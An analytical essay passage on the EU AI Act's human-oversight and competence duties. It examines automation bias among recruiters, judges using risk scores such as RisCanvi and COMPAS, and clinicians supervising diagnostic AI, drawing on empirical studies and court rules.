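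Awareness is also hard to prove, because it is a state of mind. Asking people about it may not help much. In the French experiment, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI were practically uncorrelated with their scores. An authority could instead treat biased decisions as evidence that the supervisor lacked awareness, but a single decision rarely shows bias. The recruiter may have approved one bad shortlist because she was tired or because she honestly agreed with it. Re-running her decisions as an experiment would usually cost too much.

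Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical route for now. A psychologist could review what the employer told its supervisors about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions. There would be no need to establish what the recruiter was thinking if the log showed that she approved each shortlist within five seconds.

Even then, the expert has to know which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider promises that its hiring tool will select every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. The tool picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool has missed its target, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. A supervisor could reasonably find the list fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's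 80% figure. The expert therefore has no clear basis for calling her acceptance of the list automation bias.

Divided responsibility makes enforcement even harder. The causes of automation bias include screen design, which the provider controls, and workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. Article 14 mentions the bias but addresses the provider, while Article 26(2), which addresses the deployer, does not mention it. If the recruiter approves a bad list after spending 96 seconds per CV on a confusing screen, the provider and the employer can each blame the factors the other controls.

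Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading the two articles together, so that deployers must also enable awareness as far as they control the causes. They call this reading plausible, and it seems sensible, since "necessary competence" would mean little if it left out the only bias the Act names. But courts don't have to accept it, and even if they did, the duty would still cover only awareness.

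Efforts to counter automation bias can go too far. The Act mentions automation bias but not the opposite tendency to distrust a good system, so a provider could protect itself by designing software that encourages supervisors to overrule it. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the harm would then fall on the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. The Estonian lesson produced this kind of distrust on a small scale, making pupils reject more of the right answers.

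They mainly propose that harmonised standards, the technical specifications meant to help companies apply the Act, should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that the requirements change as the evidence does. The most thorough version would require testing each oversight arrangement for the bias, but they doubt that lawmakers would impose that cost on every high-risk system. A cheaper version would be a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. On present evidence, such a checklist should give more space to workload, task expertise and tested on-screen warnings than to teaching people about the bias.

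## Judges and court staff

A judge usually has the authority to reject an AI system's output, which a recruiter may lack. Nobody can order her to follow a risk score, and she can discard a machine-written draft without asking a manager. In courts, the competence duty therefore depends mostly on whether she understands what the software has produced and whether the duty covers her at all.

### Which court tools are high-risk

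Point 8(a) of Annex III to the AI Act covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises judgments or checks whether someone has paid a court fee, fall outside it. In the European Commission's examples, one extra function can be enough to change a tool's status:

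| Tool | Not high-risk | High-risk, or possibly so |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Turns speech at a hearing into text | Also picks out the key arguments for the judge |
| Case intake | Sorts claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Also recommends whether a claim is admissible |
| Case-law search | Finds judgments by keyword or area of law | Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case |
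| Checking a draft | Lists facts that the judge's draft has not addressed | Also suggests how to resolve them |

Some tools that are not classed as high-risk could still mislead a judge. The Commission does not treat software that builds a timeline from the evidence as high-risk, because the software organises the evidence without evaluating it. If the timeline leaves out a phone call, the judge may never look for it, and Article 26(2) does not require a competent person to check the timeline.

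Scores that predict reoffending usually come under a different part of Annex III, the one on law enforcement, which covers the authorities that carry out criminal penalties. A prison service that scores its prisoners is therefore the deployer and must appoint competent supervisors. A judge who reads the score in a parole report may not count as a deployer, like a lender who buys a score from a credit agency.

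It is also unclear whether the Act covers the simplest scoring tools, because it defines AI systems as ones that infer how to produce their output. One example is RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. *RisCanvi*, an El País article by Pascual (2021), says that the tool involves no AI, and one of its creators told Pascual that it used basic regression techniques. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes it as a machine-learning system and treats this kind of risk assessment as high-risk under the Act.

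### Turning "high risk" into a rate

Catalan prison staff rate each prisoner on up to 43 factors, such as history of violence, education and family support. The RisCanvi tool uses these ratings to classify the prisoner's risk of several outcomes, including violent reoffending, as low, medium or high. The result goes into reports that judges consider when they decide on parole. According to Euronews (2024), an audit by the consultancy Eticas found that RisCanvi had directly affected about 7,713 people's cases as of 2022.

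A judge who reads "high risk" of violent reoffending might reasonably assume that the prisoner will probably attack someone. Martínez Garay (2016), in *Errores conceptuales en la estimación de riesgo de reincidencia*, used official data to work out what the label had meant for 648 people who left prison in 2010. The data recorded who had returned to prison for a violent crime by the end of 2013:

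| RisCanvi label | People released | Returned for a violent crime | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130 | 34 | 26.2% |
| Moderate | 171 | 20 | 11.7% |
| Low | 347 | 16 | 4.6% |
| All | 648 | 70 | 10.8% |

About one in four people in the "high risk" group returned for a violent crime. That group was 5.7 times as likely to do so as the "low risk" group, so the tool was useful for ranking people. But a judge can learn from a rank only that this prisoner is riskier than others. She needs the probability of a violent crime to decide whether the danger justifies keeping him in prison.

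The official study called the tool's performance "excellent" because it had given a high or moderate label to 54 of the 70 people who reoffended, or 77%. The 77% is the tool's sensitivity. The judge needs the tool's positive predictive value, which is the share of people with those labels who reoffended. That was 54 of 301, or 18%.

The two figures are easy to confuse. Pascual and AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* both wrongly reported that 77% of the prisoners labelled medium or high risk had reoffended. The AlgorithmWatch article later says that over four in five predictions of reoffending were wrong, which contradicts the 77% claim. Two journalists writing about the tool made this mistake, so a judge with a full list of hearings can make it too.

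The 26% figure for the label can change. It comes from an early version of RisCanvi and leaves out crimes that never led to prison. Staff may also have given "high risk" prisoners more treatment or supervision, which would have lowered the rate. A competent judge would ask for an up-to-date version of the table.

### What else the judge needs to know

A judge needs to know what the tool predicts and over what period. In Singh and Castillo's data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 39% were followed by a new prison sentence for any kind of crime within five years. The rate for violent crime in the earlier group was 10.8% over about three and a half years. "High risk" could describe very different people depending on which of these outcomes the tool predicts.

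A judge also needs to know whose records the developers used to build and test the tool. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) reports that prisons still use a ten-factor table from 1993 when making these decisions, and that more than 200 provincial court decisions cited it in 2024. Prisoners, sentencing law and policing have changed since 1993, so a judge would need recent evidence that the table still works.

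A prisoner's RisCanvi score may be out of date. The rules call for a new assessment every six months, but Singh and Castillo found longer gaps in most prisoners' records. A study reported by the Catalan newspaper Ara in 2025 found that roughly 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no valid assessment.

Error rates by group are harder to interpret. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. Its overall accuracy was similar for black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, but it wrongly labelled black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often, as FAIR-PReSONS, a project site hosted by the University of the Aegean, explains. This can happen even if the label means exactly the same thing for both groups. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people from each of two groups:

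| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| People labelled "high risk" | 50 | 30 |
| "High risk" people who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 18 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders labelled "high risk" | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

In both groups, 60% of the people labelled "high risk" reoffend, and the tool gives that label to 60% of the reoffenders. But people who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to be labelled "high risk" in Group A as in the other group. Changing the cut-off for one group could narrow this gap, but then "high risk" would no longer mean a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise all these figures. A judge should be able to tell which of the figures a lawyer is quoting, even though she can't solve this problem.

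RisCanvi has a similar problem. In 2021 Castillo told Pascual that he had found no evidence of major discrimination, but Singh and Castillo now cite a 2024 external audit that they say found significantly different false positive rates for Spaniards and foreigners. The Catalan justice department told Ara that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 had found a "robust predictive capacity". Both audit findings can be true, but a judge who hears only the department's account will not know to ask about false positives among foreigners.

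An equally accurate formula might also have given the same prisoner a different label. Singh and Castillo built many such formulas and found that they disagreed less often than theory allows. When the formulas do disagree, the researchers suggest using the lowest predicted risk. A judge could apply the same idea without mathematics by giving little weight to a score that only just crosses a threshold.

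### What judges do with the scores

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson compared their decisions before and after the change, and found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

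Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just above or below the cut-off for recommending an alternative to prison. The two groups were nearly identical, so any sudden difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those who just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

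Fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative received one, so the judges were not following it blindly. Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the reform. For nonviolent offenders, total imprisonment stayed the same because shorter sentences for some people balanced longer ones for others. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

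One reason was that judges went easier on young defendants, who scored high because young people reoffend more. The tool still made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. If judges had always followed its recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points.

A judge's harmful overrides are hard to count because a judge may depart from the tool's score without disputing its prediction. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence may agree that he is likely to reoffend but consider him less to blame because of his age. In the later published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the judges' departures from the tool as systematic and "suggestive of alternative objectives". Training judges to follow the score more closely would have changed the aims of sentencing as well as its accuracy.

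Discretion did not always help vulnerable defendants, though. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated white defendants with high scores more leniently than black defendants with the same scores. A judge who knew the tool's error rates well could still do this without noticing.

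The only randomised evidence of this kind comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a trial of a pretrial risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the score before deciding on bail. The team reported in 2023 that seeing the score had little overall effect on the decisions, and found in a 2025 analysis that it did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate either. The score alone would have done worse than the judge, so the lack of improvement was not due to the judge overriding a more accurate tool.

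Trials like this are hard to interpret because nobody knows what a detained person would have done if released. If a judge releases a defendant whom the tool rated high-risk and he commits a crime, her mistake is visible, but if she detains one whom it rated low-risk, nobody can show that she was wrong. A court that graded judges on their visible mistakes would therefore encourage them to detain more people.

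Judges also use scores for purposes other than prediction. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to handle competing institutional pressures. Some judges interviewed by Stevenson and Doleac pointed out that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who would not have. A low score gives some political protection to a judge who wants to be lenient.

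### How rarely prison staff overrule RisCanvi

In Catalonia, most opportunities to overrule the RisCanvi software come before the judge sees the file. Around 100 "validators" among the prison staff decide whether to accept the risk level it calculates. Jordi Camps, an official in the justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators agreed with the software in at least 95% of cases. He told Pascual that staff changed the result in 1% of cases.

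Those figures come from one official and do not measure how often the staff should have disagreed. The outcomes RisCanvi predicts are hard to predict, so it seems unlikely that careful professionals would independently reach the same answer 95% of the time. Changing 1% of its results might be enough if it were nearly always right.

Staff who agree with a risk score may have adjusted its inputs to produce it. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) held discussion groups with justice department staff. Participants said that staff sometimes "compensate" for a high rating on one factor by lowering another, so that the final score matches what they already think of the prisoner. The log does not record these overrides. The official figures may therefore overstate how much staff defer to the software,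 and they cannot be used to count corrective and harmful overrides accurately.

When Portela and colleagues tested people on 11 realistic cases, specialists in criminology and prison work changed their predictions in 37% of cases after seeing the algorithm's answer. The accuracy of the specialists and data scientists together rose from 64% to 71%, while the algorithm alone scored 75%. Accuracy here is the chance of rating a random reoffender as higher risk than a random non-reoffender, so guessing would score 50%. The groups were small, and the algorithm was an improved version of RisCanvi.

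The professionals generally regarded a risk above 30% as high. In Martínez Garay's data, even the people whom RisCanvi labelled "high risk" fell below that, at 26%. Printing the percentage beside the label could therefore change how staff and judges interpret the label.

*El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026) argues that human oversight of RisCanvi does not work in practice. It cites a figure that workers accept algorithmic recommendations 70% to 90% of the time, but this figure seems to come from a vendor and is not about prisons. The paper's argument about incentives is more convincing. An official who overrules the score takes the blame if the prisoner reoffends, while one who accepts it can blame the statistics.

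### Invented citations in court orders

Generative tools require different skills because the judge is checking text rather than a number. The work is slow but straightforward. She has to confirm that each case cited in a draft exists, that it supports the point it is cited for, and that no later court has overturned it.

A case that the draft leaves out is harder to catch than one it invents, and the missing case may be the one that should have decided the matter. It helps to search for opposing authority before reading the draft, and to compare the draft with what the losing side cited.

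Several courts have issued orders that nobody had checked properly:

- In Georgia, a trial judge signed an order in a divorce case that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted it. In June 2025, in *Shahid v. Esaam*, the state's Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.
- In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings with serious errors, including invented quotations. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Neals adopted a written AI policy. Wingate began requiring a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of the cases attached.
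- In Brazil, a federal judge signed a decision citing precedents that ChatGPT had made up. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, opened an investigation in 2023.

In the American cases, the judges relied on someone who had trusted an AI tool, so a training rule that covered only judges would have missed the clerk, the intern and the lawyer. The Georgia judge may not have known that AI was involved. Even in the EU, Article 26(2) might not have applied to any of these cases, because ChatGPT and Perplexity are general-purpose tools that their makers do not sell for deciding cases. A court also cannot appoint a supervisor for a tool that an intern uses secretly.

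### What courts' own rules require

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered Eric Loomis's objection that neither he nor the court could examine how COMPAS had weighed the factors in his risk score. The court still allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any presentence report that includes a score to carry written warnings that the company that makes COMPAS keeps the formula secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minorities, that its developers must keep updating it, and that it identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals.

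The warnings cover much of what a judge should know, but contain no figures. A judge learns that the tool may treat minorities unfairly, but not how often it does so or in which direction she should correct for it. She might ignore the score entirely or use it as before. Experiments suggest that one-off warnings do little to help people tell good advice from bad.

| Rule | Main limit on using AI | Training |
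|---|---|---|
| *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin, 2016 | Written warnings, and no sentence that rests on the score | None required |
| Resolution 615/2025, Brazil | The judge must review the output and remains fully responsible | Required for people who use outside language models |
| Law 132/2025, Italy | Only a judge may interpret the law, weigh evidence and decide | The justice minister must promote it, but judges need not complete it |
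| Judicial guidance, England and Wales | Judges are responsible for whatever they issue in their name | None required, though judges should understand a tool's limits before using it |

Brazil's rule, which the National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, is the strictest on training. Judges and staff who use commercial language models must take specific training on the models' limits and risks. A national committee sets the outline of the programme, and the courts and their schools teach it. The rule also bans basing judicial decisions on tools that assess people's personality or behaviour to predict reoffending, so a Brazilian judge should never have to interpret a score like RisCanvi's.

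Italy's law addresses training without making it a condition of using AI. It also requires the justice ministry to authorise AI systems in the ordinary courts until the AI Act is fully in effect. The English guidance is more practical than either law but is not binding. It warns that AI chatbots are a poor way to research anything judges cannot verify themselves. None of these rules requires judges to show that they can read a risk score or find a missing precedent.

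### Judicial independence

Compulsory training could give a government influence over the judges who rule on its actions. A justice ministry that wrote the test could fail judges it disliked, or teach that a good judge rarely departs from the tool's score. In Virginia, for example, an official who wanted longer sentences for young offenders could have described the judges' leniency as poor use of the tool and sent them on a course.

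In 2003, the Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, said that training for serving judges should normally be voluntary. It accepted compulsory training in exceptional cases, such as when a judge takes up a different kind of work or the law changes fundamentally. Starting to use software that drafts judgments could plausibly qualify. The AI Act also gives judges some protection, because the authorities that enforce it may not interfere with them when they act in their judicial capacity.

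A judicial council, the body that manages judges' careers in many countries, could set and run the training in place of a ministry. Brazil already does roughly this. But a council's independence depends on its members. The European Court of Human Rights has found that Poland's council lost its independence from the government and parliament after a 2017 reform. A council of judges might also be lenient with its colleagues, though it could publish overall results without naming anyone.

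An AI literacy test can ask a judge to explain what a 26% risk means, or to identify two invented cases and a missing precedent in a draft, because these questions have right answers. It should not grade her on whether she would release a prisoner.

A court could also let a judge who declined the training keep her post and her cases but deny her access to the drafting software. This avoids most of the threat to independence, since no judge has a right to a particular program. It works less well for risk scores, which are in the file whether or not she has learned to read them. The prison service could leave out the label on those scores unless it also supplies the table of actual rates.

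## Doctors and other clinicians

A radiologist who supervises scan-reading software has a medical degree, years of specialist training and a licence she can lose. Unlike many recruiters, she could do the whole job without the software. A hospital might reasonably assume she already has the "necessary competence" and that the competence duty adds only paperwork.

Medicine is a hard test of the duty because clinicians already have task expertise, which seems to protect people from automation bias better than AI courses do. They should therefore be among the best supervisors available, and a law about AI competence should add little. The evidence only partly supports this. Experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice from the software better than beginners do, but many still follow it, and using the software may weaken the expertise that protects them.

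### What the manufacturer and the hospital each owe

Most medical AI in the EU falls under both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. The Medical Device Regulation requires the manufacturer to reduce the risk of user error, taking into account what users know, and to state in the instructions any special training they need. The AI Act also requires the manufacturer to provide the oversight features in Article 14.

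The Medical Device Regulation has no general rule requiring hospitals to let only competent staff use a device, but some countries do. In Germany, only people with the necessary training, or knowledge and experience, may use a medical device, so a German hospital already has something close to a competence duty for its scan-reading software. From August 2028, Article 26(2) of the AI Act will impose such a duty on hospitals across the EU and also require them to give human supervisors the necessary authority and support.

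Hospitals were nearly exempted from this duty before it took effect. In a proposal to revise device law, the European Commission (2025) wanted to move medical devices to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply, as later happened with machinery. Parliament wanted the same, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Article 26 would then not have covered most scan-reading software. In May 2026 the Council and Parliament agreed to leave devices where they were, according to *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a guide by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The industry association MedTech Europe was disappointed because it had wanted manufacturers to follow device law alone (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026).

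The Commission may still trim some of the manufacturer's duties, but the hospital's duty stays in full. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature that only saves time or adds convenience no longer makes a device high-risk unless its failure would endanger someone. Taylor Wessing expect the wider argument to return in the pending revision of device law, so lawmakers could still remove the duty that hospitals are preparing for.

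### Radiologists and wrong advice

The best-known evidence that experts follow bad advice is a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product that did not actually exist. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

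| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was right, the three groups did almost equally well. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the software got right would learn little about which of them could supervise it.

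Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice the share of wrong suggestions that inexperienced ones did, but they still misread over half of the mammograms on which the system was wrong. By the break-even rule, they would improve on a system only if the system was wrong more than about 28% of the time. For inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 51%.

These percentages don't apply directly to clinical practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The table also compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how much worse bad advice is than no advice.

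A later eye-tracking study did make that comparison, having ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. With the prompts, the readers caught a median of 39% of the cancers that the software missed, compared with 71% when they read alone. They also looked at the cancers less, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie's report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. These were errors of omission by people whose job is to search images for possible cancers. The study was small, though, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

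In other experiments, experience protected people almost completely. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

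*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar gap among 20 radiology trainees. Misleading risk estimates cut the share of correct treatment recommendations from 77% to 45% among trainees in their first three years, but only from 91% to 89% among those in their last two. The senior trainees' median confidence in the estimates was 5 out of 5 when the estimates were right and 1 when they were misleading.

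The type of advice may explain part of the difference between these experts and those in the mammography experiment. A mark on a brain scan shows where to look, so an expert can check it in seconds, but a suspicion rating sums up a whole image, so an expert has to redo most of the reading to check it. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally under both labels. Part of what a supervisor needs may therefore be a general skill in weighing advice, which medical schools could teach without mentioning AI.

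### The 2026 trials

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch said the team wanted to find ways of presenting AI output that would encourage radiologists to think critically, according to RSNA (2023), the radiology society that published the study. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave each of 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with a short history and at least one scan per case. Some radiologists worked alone, while the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a bare answer, a ranked list of five possibilities, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning.

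| What the radiologist saw | Accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong AI diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. The ranked list did worst, although doctors are taught to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but radiologists who saw it followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the answer. Some of the reasoning's advantage may have come from GPT-4 being more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning (right in 80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). When the researchers kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or wrong,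 the reasoning no longer made a significant difference.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to some of the consultations and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% of the time without it. The study's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

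The assistant also ran in the background when doctors could not see its suggestions. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it. The gap could be due to chance, and most of the agreement had nothing to do with automation bias. A hospital that attributed every shared error to blind trust in the software would therefore include errors that doctors would have made without it.

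The largest trial with real patients, MASAI in Sweden, had much more encouraging results. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which software helped decide which mammograms needed a second reader. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, which matters because a tired or over-trusting reader would have missed more of them.

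The MASAI trial shows that clinicians and software can work well together in a carefully run programme. It does not show how much the radiologists improved on the software, because no group of women had their mammograms read by software alone. A hospital could cite the trial as a good reason to buy such a system, but would still need evidence about its own supervisors.

### Losing the skill that supervision depends on

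Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel with a camera. One measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find a growth that could become cancerous. Four centres had begun using software that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, but the endoscopists still did some examinations without it.

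In the three months before the AI software was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This is the only direct evidence of skill loss that *Augmentation or erosion?* found. It is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The endoscopists may also have kept their skill but made less effort when the software was off. Nobody knows whether the effect lasts or occurs in other specialties.

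Patients could still benefit overall. In two randomised trials, similar software raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If detection falls by 6 points in unassisted examinations, a hospital's overall detection rate still rises as long as it uses the software in more than about 30% to 40% of examinations. This estimate is rough because it combines studies with different patients and starting detection rates.

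The loss of unassisted skill matters for supervision even if the hospital benefits overall. An endoscopist needs that skill to find what the software has missed. If it fades, she can become a worse supervisor while keeping the same certificate and authority.

A one-off competence check would miss this loss of skill, because the hospital would probably run the check before the doctor started using the software, when her skill was at its best. A later test with the software switched on could also miss it, since the software would find many of the adenomas for her. To detect the loss, the hospital would have to test her repeatedly without AI.

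One endoscopist's routine detection rate is hard to interpret. The endoscopists in the study averaged about 34 unassisted examinations each in the second period. With so few, chance alone would typically move a person's detection rate by about 8 percentage points, which is more than the fall the study found. To detect such a fall reliably, a hospital would need to pool results across staff, collect them for longer or use a standard set of recorded examinations.

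Younger clinicians may never acquire the skill. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, call this "never-skilling". A student who asks a chatbot why a patient is short of breath may not learn to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. The evidence is still thin, but the early-stage radiology trainees show why this matters, since they had the least knowledge to fall back on when the AI was wrong. One method Liu and colleagues describe requires trainees to state their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, which gives them practice and gives their teacher something to assess.

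### When the AI is the better diagnostician

It is no longer safe to assume that the supervisor is roughly as good at the task as the system. MAI-DxO, the system in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests, as a doctor would. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

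The comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article on a Korean news site, reports the objection that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. The comparison is still relevant to a small hospital at night, which may have only a generalist on duty. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the results do not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study at a Boston hospital.

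Suppose that generalist supervises the system on the very hard cases. Even if she always found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, she would have to be about five times as likely to overrule a wrong diagnosis as a right one to avoid adding errors. If she found the right answer only 36% of the time, she would have to be about 14 times as likely. Her success rate would probably be below 36%, because the cases the software gets wrong are unlikely to be the easy ones.

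Doctors do not automatically do better with help from an AI system that outperforms them either. In an older trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why, but the physicians evidently failed to use much of the help GPT-4 could have provided.

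The most useful skill for a clinician supervising a diagnostic system may be knowing when not to overrule it. A vague feeling that the diagnosis is odd is weak evidence against a system that is right four times out of five, especially in rare diseases, where the right answer often looks odd. A specific fact, such as a test result that rules the diagnosis out, is much better evidence. The clinician could also order another test or call a specialist, which does less harm than a wrong override and may settle the question.

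Legal pressure makes this harder because a doctor may face a claim for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. In an opinion article that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites, Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a better reason than "the system produced it".

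A weaker diagnostician can still be good at **checking the inputs**. The software may have the wrong patient's blood test, an old medication list or a blurred scan, and the person at the bedside is often the only one who can tell. In the Spanish trial, the assistant's only input was the conversation, so supervising it included taking a good history. If the doctor never asked about a recent flight, neither the doctor nor the assistant could use it to suspect a blood clot.

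**Recognising cases outside the system's range** is harder. A doctor who reads in the instructions that the manufacturer tested the software only on adults can refuse to use it on a child, but she can't easily see if it performs badly on the hospital's ordinary patients. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before independent researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false.

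A nurse who answered those alerts one at a time would know that many were false, but she would have no list of the patients for whom no alert came. Only the hospital can compile that list. The AI Act's duty to monitor the system supports the competence duty because training would not enable the nurse to calculate a miss rate from her own shift.

### The American rules for reading mammograms

Lawmakers can define competence much more exactly than the AI Act does. Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, American radiologists who interpret mammograms must meet numerical requirements set by the Food and Drug Administration:

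| When | What the radiologist needs |
|---|---|
| Before reading independently | A medical licence, board certification or three months' training in mammography, 60 hours of education in it, and 240 examinations read under supervision, normally within six months |
| To keep reading | 960 examinations over 24 months and 15 continuing-education credits over 36 months |
| Before using a new type of mammography | 8 hours of training in it |
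| After reading too few | Supervised reading of 240 examinations, or enough to reach 960 in 24 months if that is fewer |

An inspector can check these figures against a log, and a radiologist who falls short must stop reading independently until she meets them. Clinics must also compare each radiologist's findings with biopsy results every year. Since September 2024, this review has had to include her cancer detection rate and how often she recalls women for more tests.

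The rules deal with skill loss better than a one-off certificate would, because they account for competent radiologists getting out of practice. But an examination counts whether or not AI was used. A radiologist could meet the requirement by reading all 960 with the software's marks already on the screen, even if she could no longer find a cancer without them.

The volume is also too low to show whether she catches the software's mistakes. At the Swedish trial's detection rates, 960 examinations would yield about five or six detected cancers. If the software missed one cancer in five, she would see about one of its misses every two years. A rule written for AI could keep the reading requirement but have her do part of the reading without AI, and add cases with known AI errors.

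### Who may refuse to pay for treatment

Health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, and they use software to review requests. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars the software from denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

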